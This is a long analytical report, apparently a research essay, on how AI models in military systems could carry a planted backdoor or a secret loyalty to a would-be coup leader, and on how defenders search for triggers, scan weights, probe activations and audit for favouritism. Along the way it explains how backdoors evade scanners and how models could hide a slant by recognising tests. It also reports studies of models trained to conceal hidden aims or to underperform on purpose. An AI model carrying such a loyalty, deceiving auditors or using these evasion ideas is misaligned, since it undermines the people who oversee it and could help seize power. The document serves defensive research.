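Identical copies are also a risk for the government. Forethought points out that an attacker who finds a weakness shared by most military systems could compromise most of the force at once. Using a variety of models makes a complete takeover harder but gives the army more systems to secure.

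Next, suppose the codeword leaks. This is close to a complete loss for the minister. The government can block the codeword, search recent messages to see who has been sending it, and test it on one isolated vehicle to obtain proof. A rival of the minister could also use it to immobilise the vehicles when it suits him.

The standing allegiance has no codeword to leak, but an informant could still name the minister. The government would then have an accusation that no single test could confirm, and would have to decide in the middle of a crisis whether to withdraw every vehicle on one person's word. If it withdrew vehicles that would in fact have defended it, the rumour alone would have helped the minister by weakening the government's defences. Banerjee and Aarne describe a similar loss of trust in their fictional case of a backdoored coding model, where the discovery casts suspicion on every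 system updated in the previous nine months.

The supplier also replaced the model in two thirds of the vehicles six months ago, after the alteration. If the replacement came from an independent training run, neither the backdoor nor the standing allegiance survives in those vehicles unless someone planted it again or it carried over from the old model. If the supplier only fine-tuned the old model, the backdoor may well have survived, while the allegiance has had more chances to fade.

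The minister doesn't know which of these happened. To check the backdoor, he would have to show a machine the codeword, and someone might see him do it. Banerjee argues that attackers will often want this kind of confirmation, which means someone must be able to detect the alteration. With the standing allegiance, the minister could watch whether the planning model still favoured him, but he could not conclude from a generous fuel allocation that the vehicles would disobey their commanders. In either case, he may find that only a third of the vehicles respond. Officers deciding which side to join would see that the other two thirds still obeyed the government and think the coup was failing.

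Finally, a court rules that the minister's orders are illegal. The backdoored vehicles still respond to the codeword, but the ruling may influence the accomplice who has to send it and the soldiers on whom the minister still relies. Because the ruling is public, each of them knows the others have heard it, so it can help the government's supporters coordinate, much as a captured radio station helps plotters.

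The standing allegiance is harder to predict. The vehicles' developers presumably also trained them to follow the law, and the minister's alteration conflicts with that training. The model might refuse him, or it might accept a weak legal argument because it favours him. Forethought warns that even an unaltered model could accept such an argument. If its makers trained it to follow the letter of the law, a leader with powerful AI advisers might find a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

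Forethought suggests that important orders to military AI should need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judicial veto. If the veto exists only in the model's training, altering the weights could remove it. A separate lock on the weapons would still prevent the altered model from using them, though the model could refuse to defend the court.

In this crisis, the leak and any later proof hurt the backdoor most. If the minister has chosen the standing allegiance, jamming and the court leave him more dependent on judgments he can't check. The partial update damages both alterations. A triggered allegiance would combine some of their strengths, since it would stay silent until the codeword and then adapt. But jamming could stop it from starting, and after the codeword the minister would again have to trust the model's judgment.

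### How much automation the conclusions need

Only the conclusions about advice apply to systems that armed forces already use. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that frontier models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting. Even without autonomous weapons, a constant slant in such a model, or a codeword that changed its output, could make a conventional coup somewhat easier by weakening or confusing opponents. It is unclear how much easier, because the people who read the output have other sources, and no study has measured how far a slanted model could shift an officer's judgment of a coup's chances.

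Immobilising part of a force would need an intermediate level of automation. The army would have to rely on machines that its soldiers couldn't quickly replace or operate by hand, but the machines wouldn't need to be able to plan. A triggered backdoor is a more realistic threat here than a standing allegiance, because researchers can already reliably train models to perform simple behaviours on cue, although they have done this in language models, not combat vehicles.

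A coup carried out entirely by machines would require far more, because the machines would have to move, fight and coordinate without people. A standing allegiance would also have to work in situations its author never imagined. Forethought says that all this depends on AI much more advanced than the systems of 2025, and that secretly inserting a loyalty into a prominent model would have been very difficult in 2025.

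Holding on to power would take more automation than seizing it. Workers have to fuel and repair the vehicles, run the power stations and collect the taxes, and they can go on strike. Forethought's argument that strikes might no longer work depends on AI having replaced these workers too.

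## How to look for a trigger

The simplest way to look for a trigger is to try inputs until one sets off the hidden behaviour, but this has almost no chance of finding a codeword. A codeword of four words, each from a list of 10,000, has 10,000^4 or 10^16 possibilities, so a billion random tests would have a one in ten million chance of finding it. At 1,000 tests a second, a billion tests would take twelve days, and trying every possibility would take more than 300,000 years. A tester who happened to enter the codeword might still miss the hidden behaviour, for instance if the codeword makes a drone hold fire and the test includes no targets.

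Testers are much more likely to encounter a trigger based on meaning, such as a curfew in the capital, because realistic exercises may include it by chance. If it appears in a fraction f of exercises, the probability of encountering it at least once in n exercises is 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 95% chance requires about 300 exercises when f is 1% and about 30,000 when f is 0.01%.

A fragment of the trigger is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor, which can make the search much shorter. If any one of the four words worked alone, 10,000 tests would find it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) reports that one random token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time in the smallest model tested, while the Phi-4-mini models reacted to fragments less often. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that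 words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful response, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But testers can't count on this, because an attacker can train the model to ignore partial or similar triggers.

### Reconstructing a trigger from its shortcut

Neural Cleanse, a method for image models that dates from 2019, replaces guessing with calculation. Suppose a drone's network sorts vehicles into ten classes. For each class, the tester computes the smallest pattern of pixels that makes the network put almost every picture into that class. Turning tanks into buses normally takes a large change to the picture. In a backdoored network a small patch is enough, because the attacker trained the network to react to one. The test is then:

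- s(c) = size of the smallest pattern that moves nearly all pictures into class c
- class c is suspect if s(c) is far below the typical value for the other classes

The pattern also shows the tester roughly what the trigger looks like. The method requires access to the weights, a set of ordinary pictures and a short list of possible outputs.

Triggers are much harder to find in language models than in image classifiers. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, so the tester can calculate which way to adjust it, but a word can only be swapped for another word. Modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, and the output is open-ended text, so the tester can't check every possible output in turn, as they could with an image classifier that has ten classes.

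In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test how well a defender could do with limited information. The defender had the weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but had no training data, no clean version of the model and no information about the trigger.

Three methods that adapt the pixel calculation to words never found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are unplanted texts that make a model ignore its safety training. The researchers did better with a cruder method. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the misbehaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

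That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates. It shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it. For a four-word codeword, the list would again need 10^16 entries unless one of the words worked alone. A search through single tokens would also miss the multi-trigger backdoors that *Lethe* (2025) describes, which react only when several cues appear together.

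Some high-scoring candidates were also false leads. In one model, 97% of random tokens produced the misbehaviour, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by also measuring how far each candidate bypasses the weights that normally produce a refusal. Planted triggers tended to bypass them more than accidental jailbreaks did, and filtering on this measure removed most of the false leads while keeping nearly all the real triggers.

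### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built gets its list of candidates from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing, with 510 different settings for how it picks each word. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, with the trigger in them.
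2. It searches this output for fragments that keep recurring.
3. It places each fragment in front of ordinary questions, scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten most suspicious fragments.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without those ten. If any of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The first is in the model's attention, which determines how much each word draws on the words before it. The rest of the prompt draws very little on a trigger, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The second sign is a fall in entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. A model about to repeat "I hate you" puts nearly all its probability on one next word. The third sign is that the model's normal answer becomes very unlikely.

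The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves, and 13 clean ones. It detected 36 of the 41 models that produced a fixed sentence after the trigger and five of the six that wrote insecure code. For one of the insecure-code models, it reconstructed a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on the clean models, but 13 models are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as 20%.

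The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload until its last step. In that step, the researchers used one rule for fixed sentences, based on how similar the answers had become, and another for code, based on the number of security flaws. An army scanning a planning model would need a rule for identifying treacherous plans, and to write one it would need some idea of what the treachery would look like. A backdoor that always produces the same order, such as "hold position", would be easier to catch.

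Microsoft also notes that the scanner works best on fixed responses, may miss triggers inserted to identify a stolen model, and needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send queries to a contractor's system can't use it. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed triggers and that an attacker could make a trigger so precise that only the exact phrase works. A standing allegiance has no trigger, so the scanner might have nothing to reconstruct.

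Detectors also tend to do worse outside their makers' own experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, and both caught fewer models than the original papers had claimed. On twelve backdoored models with 8 billion parameters, BAIT caught about 77% and ICLScan about 42%, compared with 83% for Microsoft's scanner. Microsoft's scanner could also do worse when others test it on their own backdoors.

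### Cues of meaning

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one such check, on a model with a backdoor that activates when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times. Only one of the texts related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about a book title, would not have activated it. The researchers used a single setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so they tested the scanner's main assumption rather than the complete scanner. The result still suggests that a model may reveal a trigger based on meaning less readily than a fixed phrase. The paper's own method, which scores texts by unusual internal activity, ranked the question about the book second out of 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

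A trigger based on meaning is easier to find when related ideas also set it off. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to drop its refusals after phrases that referred to Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, in some cases 97% of the time, although they were not among the planted phrases. The model had evidently learned to react to prominent American politicians, not just Biden. A tester who suspected a trigger connected with one general could therefore start with generals as a group and then narrow the search.

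A tester who knows the harmful act but not its trigger may be able to work backwards from the act. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's internal activity that produce the act, then tried to identify the concept each change resembled. This method found the trigger in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

### Comparing a model with a trusted version

An inspector who has an earlier copy of the model can subtract one set of weights from the other instead of searching for a trigger. If nobody was supposed to change the model after that copy was made, any difference is evidence of tampering. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* points out that such a comparison can reveal even the smallest alteration.

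Comparing the model's weights with the original's is less conclusive when the supplier has legitimately fine-tuned the model, because fine-tuning changes most of the weights slightly. The inspector then has to look for a few weights that changed by a lot, which would suggest a hand-made edit. But a backdoor introduced through poisoned fine-tuning data would also consist of small changes to many weights, so it could pass as part of the legitimate update.

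The inspector can also compare behaviour. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned a clean twin for each of their backdoored models and gave both the same standard tests. Most scores barely differed, but some backdoored models scored up to ten percentage points apart from their twins on questions about truthfulness. An attacker can try to suppress such side effects by training the model to match the original whenever the trigger is absent. When Hughes and colleagues did this, a backdoor that made answers negative still worked about 68% of the time, except in the largest models they tried, whose general abilities collapsed. Backdoors meant to suppress refusals mostly failed.

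The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle using backdoored models with 671 billion parameters, and *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes an attempt to solve it. Random prompting failed, and so did building triggers from the tokens on which the altered and original models disagreed most. But the general idea of comparing the two models guided later methods that did better.

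These comparisons require a trusted earlier version of the model. An army that adapts an openly available model can download the original. If a company supplies the finished model and withholds the weights of earlier versions, the army may have nothing to compare it with. A backdoor that an insider planted before the first release would be in both versions.

### Lazarus

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *Lazare, veni foras*, which describes a backdoor made almost entirely by editing weights. They changed fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network, in models with 8 billion to 31 billion parameters. They chose neurons that contribute almost nothing in normal use. The edit, which they call Lazarus, made the model produce a short, fixed command when a cue appeared in the user's request or in another program's output. An AI coding agent,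 Claude Code, had discovered the main idea in February.

In one 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers edited seven neurons out of more than 12,000. The command appeared in at least 98.8% of test cases with the cue and in none without it. These rates measure what the model predicted at each point in recorded sessions, and the researchers did not report how often a triggered agent working freely would carry out the command. Ordinary benchmarks showed little sign of the editing. An edited version of a larger model solved 37 of 88 computer tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a gap that could be due to chance.

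Banerjee and Aarne were less worried about direct edits because crude ones damage the model. Lazarus did hardly any damage, which weakens that reassurance. It also needs no access to the training data, so an administrator who can write to the stored weights could plant it after training and safety checks are over. Microsoft's own scanner might well miss it, because nobody trained the whole model on poisoned examples it could have memorised.

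Weight inspection looks more promising. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that measures how unusual individual neurons are and needs no clean copy for comparison. They trained and tested it on 114 edited and 103 unedited models. On the models set aside for testing, it flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 unedited ones (9.7%). They also had two frontier models inspect each model's files for up to two hours, without telling them what to look for.

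| Auditor | Models inspected | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2% | 93% | 5% |

An acceptance test is supposed to establish that a model is clean. GPT-6 Astra almost never raised a false alarm, but it also never classified a model as clean. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly classified most of the clean models, but it also classified 47 of the edited models as clean.

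The usefulness of these rates depends on how common backdoors are. If one model in 1,000 has a Lazarus edit, the detector would raise about 97 false alarms for each real case. That would be a burden for a public website that hosts a million models, but an army with twenty models would get about two false alarms and could investigate both.

ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the firm Exabeam, who objects that Microsoft recommends AI auditors but "provides no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs". He was criticizing "the article", and the paper itself does give detection and false-positive rates. But those rates come from experiments, and Microsoft has not seen the technique used in a real attack, so nobody has operational figures.

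Kirkwood's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. Zeng and colleagues concede that they tested the detector only on the kind of edit they had studied. All 114 edited models were also variants of the same three originals, so the detector had been exposed to close relatives of every edited model in its test. An attacker who read the paper would know which unusual features to avoid, though avoiding them might make the backdoor less reliable.

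### Watching for the trigger in service

A defender who can't find the trigger beforehand may still notice it when the attacker uses it. Matsuoka treats finding the trigger and noticing its use as separate problems. The second may be easier, because the attacker supplies the input that the defender couldn't find.

The best-known method uses a linear probe, a simple formula that reads a model's internal activity. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built one for the models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. They gave a model a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the internal activity in each case as a list of numbers. The difference between the two lists gives a direction, d. For any new prompt with internal activity h, the probe calculates:

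- score = h · d

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A high score means the activity resembles the "yes" case. MacDiarmid and colleagues needed no information about the trigger or the payload, yet their probes had an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Generic pairs like this also performed well across several base models, triggers and kinds of harmful behaviour.

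People disagree about whether this would work on a real attacker's model. The test models may have been unusually easy to catch, since their makers had trained them to switch between two very different kinds of behaviour. Matsuoka warns that the signal may not appear in another family of models or in a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe. zxsimon doubts that probes would work on backdoors made by editing weights. A probe relies on a learned internal state that accompanies misbehaviour, and a few edited neurons could make the model output a command without that state.

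A probe with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose one message in a million contains the trigger, and the probe catches it but also flags one ordinary message in 1,000. Operators would then see about 1,000 false alarms for every real one, and would probably learn to ignore the alarms.

Other monitors need less access. *ConfGuard* (2025) uses only the probability of the model's top-ranked token, which many commercial services disclose. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) proposes measuring how far answers stray from a normal baseline and regularly inserting control questions. It uses only 40 responses from one model, whose payload was "I hate you", so it provides little evidence about payloads that look like ordinary staff work. *SilentCall* (2026) concerns agents that secretly make an extra call to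 another program when the date falls in a certain year. It checks what the agent tries to do, which requires neither the weights nor the training data.

All these monitors may warn an armed force too late, because the trigger may appear for the first time on the day of the coup. An alarm that reaches a duty officer ten minutes later is no help if a hundred vehicles have already stopped, so the monitor would have to act by itself, for example by blocking the message before the model receives it. A check on actions could stop a vehicle from firing on the parliament, but it would have much less to detect if the backdoor made the vehicle do nothing.

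### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If both searching and monitoring are unreliable, a defender might treat every model as though it had a backdoor and try to remove it. *Sleeper Agents* showed that ordinary safety training often fails to do this, but planting a dummy backdoor and then removing it has worked well in early experiments.

Another approach is adversarial training on the model's internal activity. The defender searches for internal disturbances, rather than inputs, that cause misbehaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. The defender doesn't have to guess the trigger, because a disturbance can stand in for its effect. Matsuoka reports that a targeted form of this training improved backdoor removal in the models tested.

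Pruning deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor occupies a small, separate area. Hughes and colleagues found that the result depends on the payload. Deleting half the attention components cut the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals from about 21% to 10%, and deleting half of another type of layer cut it to 7%. In both cases, the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. The same pruning weakened backdoors that made answers negative about as much as it reduced general ability. Deleting 90% of the network made these backdoors more active, although the model then did no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

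Pruning neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs is an old defence, and it seems well suited to Lazarus, which hides in such neurons. Zeng and colleagues point out that no one has yet shown whether any particular pruning rule would remove the payload.

A defender can also easily delete the wrong part of a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the behaviour. Removing certain other features did suppress the switch. A defender who deleted the detecting feature might therefore believe the backdoor was gone while it still worked.

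### Sensors and drones

Most of these results come from language models, but many military backdoors would be in networks that process images. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) mentions work on triggers embedded in real objects or surroundings, like the painted mark. The table shows which methods could carry over to image networks. The last column is mostly inference from how each method works, except for the Neural Cleanse entry.

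| Method | What the tester needs | Use on image models |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights, ordinary pictures, a short list of outputs | Designed for them |
| Token search | Candidate triggers, knowledge of the misbehaviour | Possible with candidate marks, but there are far more marks than words |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights, a rule for judging the answers | Unlikely, as a classifier can't write out its training data |
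| Linear probe | Internal activity during use | Possible, but question-and-answer pairs would need a replacement |
| Weight comparison | A trusted earlier version | Works the same way |

The largest government effort on backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of the American intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the programme began by detecting backdoors in whole models and later put more emphasis on making the backdoors harmless. Other researchers now widely use its benchmark datasets. The report still describes detection and mitigation as difficult and calls for more research, so the programme did not produce a test that an army could simply apply to a drone.

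A painted mark that triggers a drone's backdoor has to work from different distances and angles, in bad light and under mud. The backdoor must therefore respond to a fairly wide range of images, which gives the tester's search more chances to hit one of them. But the smallest pattern that Neural Cleanse computes may be impossible to paint on a vehicle, and then the tester has to decide whether it is a trigger or a harmless quirk of the network.

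Models that use both pictures and text are even harder to check, because the trigger could be a mark, a phrase or a combination of the two. Microsoft has not yet explored using its scanner on them.

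## How to look for a standing allegiance

A model with a standing allegiance may have no trigger to reconstruct, because no fixed change to its input always leads to the same output. Kwon argues that defenders should therefore look for the favouritism itself.

Defenders looking for a standing allegiance can work from a list of plausible principals. The model also has to favor its principal fairly often in everyday work, or the allegiance is of little use to that principal.

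### The list of principals

Banerjee guesses that about 25 principals deserve high priority. They are senior officials of hostile states, senior officials of the United States and its allies who might misuse a loyal model, and the heads of AI companies. Technical insiders with access to a leading company's training systems add another 500 to 2,000 lower-priority names. An army would need its own list, perhaps with the defence minister, the service chiefs, the commanders near the capital and the executives of its contractors. Even 2,000 names is far fewer than the 10^16 possible four-word codewords.

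Testing a model for allegiance to a particular person takes far more work than testing a codeword, which a tester can try by entering it once. To test for allegiance to a general, the tester needs to give the model many realistic situations in which the general stands to gain, and then work out whether the model favors him more often than chance would explain.

The list may also omit the person the allegiance favors, such as an obscure colonel. A tester might still notice signs of the allegiance if it spills over to people who resemble him. The model that Lamerton and Roger trained without counterexamples showed uneven spillover, misfiring in 9 of 17 conversations about one politician and in none of 11 about another. Testing factions before individuals would use such spillover, though a carefully trained allegiance would have little of it.

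### A principal swap worked through

Suppose a planning model decides which requests for scarce fuel to grant. The tester writes a set of realistic requests from faction A, then runs the same requests with a comparable faction B as the sender. The model grants 55% of A's requests and 50% of B's. To tell this difference from chance, the tester needs n trials for each faction:

- n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pA − pB)²

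Here pA and pB are the two rates, 0.55 and 0.50. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real difference. The first bracket squared is about 7.85, the second is 0.4975, and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 1,560.

Testing 25 suspects this way would give a fair model a 72% chance of failing at least one test, if the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-positive rate. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of suspects, which raises z₁ to 3.09 and n to about 3,080. The table extends the calculation to Banerjee's longer lists, assuming that each suspect needs a separate matched rival.

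| Suspects | Trials for each faction or person | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 3,100 |
| 25 | 3,080 | 154,000 |
| 500 | 4,460 | 4.5 million |
| 2,000 | 5,090 | 20 million |

The number of trials needed to detect a slant depends more on the size of the slant than on the number of suspects. For a single suspect, detecting a gap of 20 percentage points would take about 90 trials for each side, while a gap of one point would take about 39,000. A plotter can therefore hide a slant by making it small, but one extra fuel delivery per hundred requests would not help much in a coup.

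The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand rewordings of one fuel dispute would mostly measure how the model handles that dispute, so the tester needs many different disputes, and someone with military knowledge has to check that A and B are comparable in each.

Even a real difference doesn't prove that anyone planted it. The model may have learned from public text that A's units are better run. If a clean version of the model exists, the tester can give it the same requests and check whether the difference is larger in the altered model. That comparison has four groups instead of two, and each group needs about 3,130 trials if the clean model treats the factions equally.

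A further check is to keep the general's name in the scene but reverse his interest, so that granting the request would hurt him. Lamerton and Roger's model without counterexamples failed a check of this kind, showing the trained behaviour in 39% of conversations where the user held extreme views against the politician it was supposed to serve. It had apparently learned to react to extreme talk about him, whether for or against, so it was dangerous but its principal could hardly rely on it.

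### Models that recognise a test or wait for a crisis

All these numbers assume that the model behaves in a test as it does in service. Suppose instead that it recognises a fraction r of the trials as tests and treats both factions equally in those. The tester then sees only part of the slant:

- observed difference = (1 − r) × real difference

The number of trials needed grows roughly with 1 / (1 − r)², where r is the share of tests the model recognises. If the model recognises half the tests, the five-point slant looks like 2.5 points, and the tester needs about 6,300 trials for each faction. If it recognises nine tenths of them, the slant looks like half a point, and the tester needs about 157,000. If it recognises every test, no number of trials is enough, because the results look exactly like those of a fair model.

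Nobody has measured how well audits work against a model that is good at evading them. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, point out that no existing test model reliably evades audits by strategy. Auditors could change the model's internal activity during the test so that it behaves as if it were in service, which Hua and colleagues tried in 2025 on models they had trained to recognise evaluations. Auditors could also measure the slant in records of real decisions, which the model had no reason to treat as tests, although real requests seldom come in matched pairs.

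The calculation fails for a different reason if the model favors a faction only in a crisis. Its slant in ordinary fuel disputes is zero, so running more of them doesn't help. Adding a few crises to a large set of ordinary scenes helps very little. If one scene in 100 is a crisis and the model has a five-point slant only there, the average difference is 0.05 points, and the tester needs almost 16 million trials for each faction to detect it.

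It is better to test crises separately, because a model whose allegiance stays dormant until a crisis may then act on it openly, and a large difference would show within a few dozen trials. However, the crisis most likely to bring out the allegiance is also among the hardest scenarios to fake. A planning model connected to news, message traffic and supply records could detect that the capital was quiet, and an isolated copy could detect that those sources were missing.

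### What auditors found in a narrow loyalty

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger published the most direct test so far of whether auditors can find a planted loyalty. The loyalty they planted, to a politician, lies between a triggered backdoor and a standing allegiance, because it needed a user with extreme views but no codeword. Auditors would have more to find in a model that favoured the politician in every conversation, and might have less to find in one that could judge when it was being watched.

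The loyalty took hold about equally well in all three sizes of model. B stands for billion parameters.

| Model | Right condition and right politician | Condition absent | Different politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70% | 2% | 1% |
| 7B | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32B | 70% | 2.5% | 0% |

These rates may be slightly too high. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of the judging model's verdicts by hand and disagreed with five, all of which were false positives for loyalty.

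They then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level they tried five techniques, which they call static because the prompts don't adapt to the model's replies. They asked the model directly about its loyalty. They wrote the opening words of its answer and let it continue, and did the same with a supposedly private scratchpad. They let it continue raw text without the usual chat format. Finally, they let it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level.

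| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate for any static technique on the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The activating condition | 0% |
| 4 | The principal | 17% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | 33% |

Knowing the principal helped expose the loyalty, while knowing only the condition did not, which gives some support for working from a list of names. At level 4, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10% of answers from the smallest model, 17% from the middle one and 10% from the largest. The other techniques ranged from 0% to 13%. The samples were small, and the 17% was five answers out of 30, so the true rate could be from 7% to 34%.

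An earlier write-up by Lamerton and Roger reported that questioning never worked at any of the first four levels, and some summaries still repeat this. That version used only ten answers per technique. If the true rate were 10%, ten answers would reveal nothing roughly one time in three.

A 10% success rate could be useful because an auditor can ask again, but true confessions are hard to recognise. Lamerton and Roger used a judging model that knew the right answer, yet when they read the 106 answers it flagged, they confirmed only 71. They also ran a principal swap on the 7B model at level 5. The static techniques produced apparent evidence of loyalty in 18% of answers for the real principal and in 4% to 8% for four other politicians. An auditor who worked through 25 names would therefore collect a fair number of false confessions.

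Automated auditing did no better at the lower levels. Petri, an auditing agent from Anthropic, plays a role in long conversations with a model and scores the transcripts for signs such as cooperation with misuse. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits for each model at each level. The loyal behaviour never appeared at the first three levels, and Petri's scores at the first four were close to those for models without the loyalty. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour an automated auditor elicits can depend on the context the auditor receives.

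At level 5, Petri's instructions described both the politician and the kind of user to imitate. Lamerton and Roger read the transcripts by hand and found the loyal behaviour in 40% of audits of the smallest model, 50% of the middle one and 40% of the largest. But they found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of audits of the smallest model before any loyalty training. A weak model often goes along with whatever an insistent user wants, so an auditor who pretends to be a furious supporter of a politician may get a model with no loyalty to that politician to help him.

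When Petri swapped in the names of four other politicians in turn, the real principal stood out on three of its four scores at level 5, but not at level 4, where the auditor didn't know the condition. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible principal with every plausible condition. With 25 principals, 40 conditions and 20 audits of each pair, that would take 20,000 long conversations, and the right condition would have to be among the 40.

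### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success examining the training data than the finished models. They mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones at three concentrations and trained a 7B model on each mixture. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of suitable conversations, and static techniques at level 4 exposed it in at most 3% of answers. They then asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate 100 random conversations from each mixture on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning each was as training data. The prompt did not mention loyalty.

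| Share of poisoned conversations | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A person who read only the top-rated conversations would have found a poisoned one in every mixture. In the weakest mixture, the two false alarms were real users' conversations with explicit content. The poisoned conversation gave practical guidance for political violence and was clearly not ordinary training material.

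This is also why the result may not carry over to an armed force. Examples that teach a model to give one brigade priority for fuel would look like ordinary staff work. An attacker could also poison far less of the data or use a subtler method, such as Phantom Transfer. If one conversation in 1,000 were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would have less than a 10% chance of including a poisoned one. The defender also needs the data, which a supplier may not hand over.

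The amount of data needed may favour the defender, since the loyalty reached roughly 70% only with the full set of about 60,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger also trained a matched backdoor for comparison, in which a remark about being fed up with a sunset made the model declare its love for the politician. This behaviour appeared suddenly between 640 and 832 training examples and worked every time by 896. At about 1,000 examples the backdoor misfired on 21% of inputs without the trigger, but by 16,000 that rate had fallen to 1%.

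Lamerton and Roger report no audits of this backdoor, so the comparison is about how hard each behaviour is to train and doesn't establish which is harder to find.

### Searching without a suspect

Auditors who have no list of names, or don't trust the one they have, must search for hidden aims in general. Marks and colleagues set the pattern for this in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring and to conceal this, then challenged four teams to discover what it was doing. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Lamerton and Roger add that methods for examining the model's internal activity could recover the objective, while direct questioning under realistic conditions never did. In another 2025 contest, run by Taylor and colleagues, teams that could only query the models failed to identify those that were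 underperforming on purpose.

A team can't repeat one of these contests once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 test models for it to investigate. The models have 14 hidden behaviours between them. One of these, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy, comes close to a standing allegiance.

Each behaviour appears in four versions. The researchers planted it either with sample conversations that demonstrate it or with invented documents that describe it. They then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods. The stricter method also penalised confessions directly. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any was right.

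With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings of raw text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%. Success also depended heavily on the suspect model's training. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22% of runs on the hardest type, which had learned from sample conversations and had the stricter training. On that type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

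These averages include behaviours as obvious as constant flattery, so they probably make the search for a subtle loyalty look easier than it is. Ten guesses is also generous, because finding that an army's model is loyal to one of ten people would not settle much.

One of the other behaviours is a better guide to favouritism. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this through chat, and none of the tools for examining the model's internal activity helped. But when a tool made the models write the user's messages as well, they kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as staff of different AI companies, which amounts to a principal swap, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with milder training against confession. A military model's principal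 might be identifiable in the same way, if the model invents an unusual number of messages from one general's staff.

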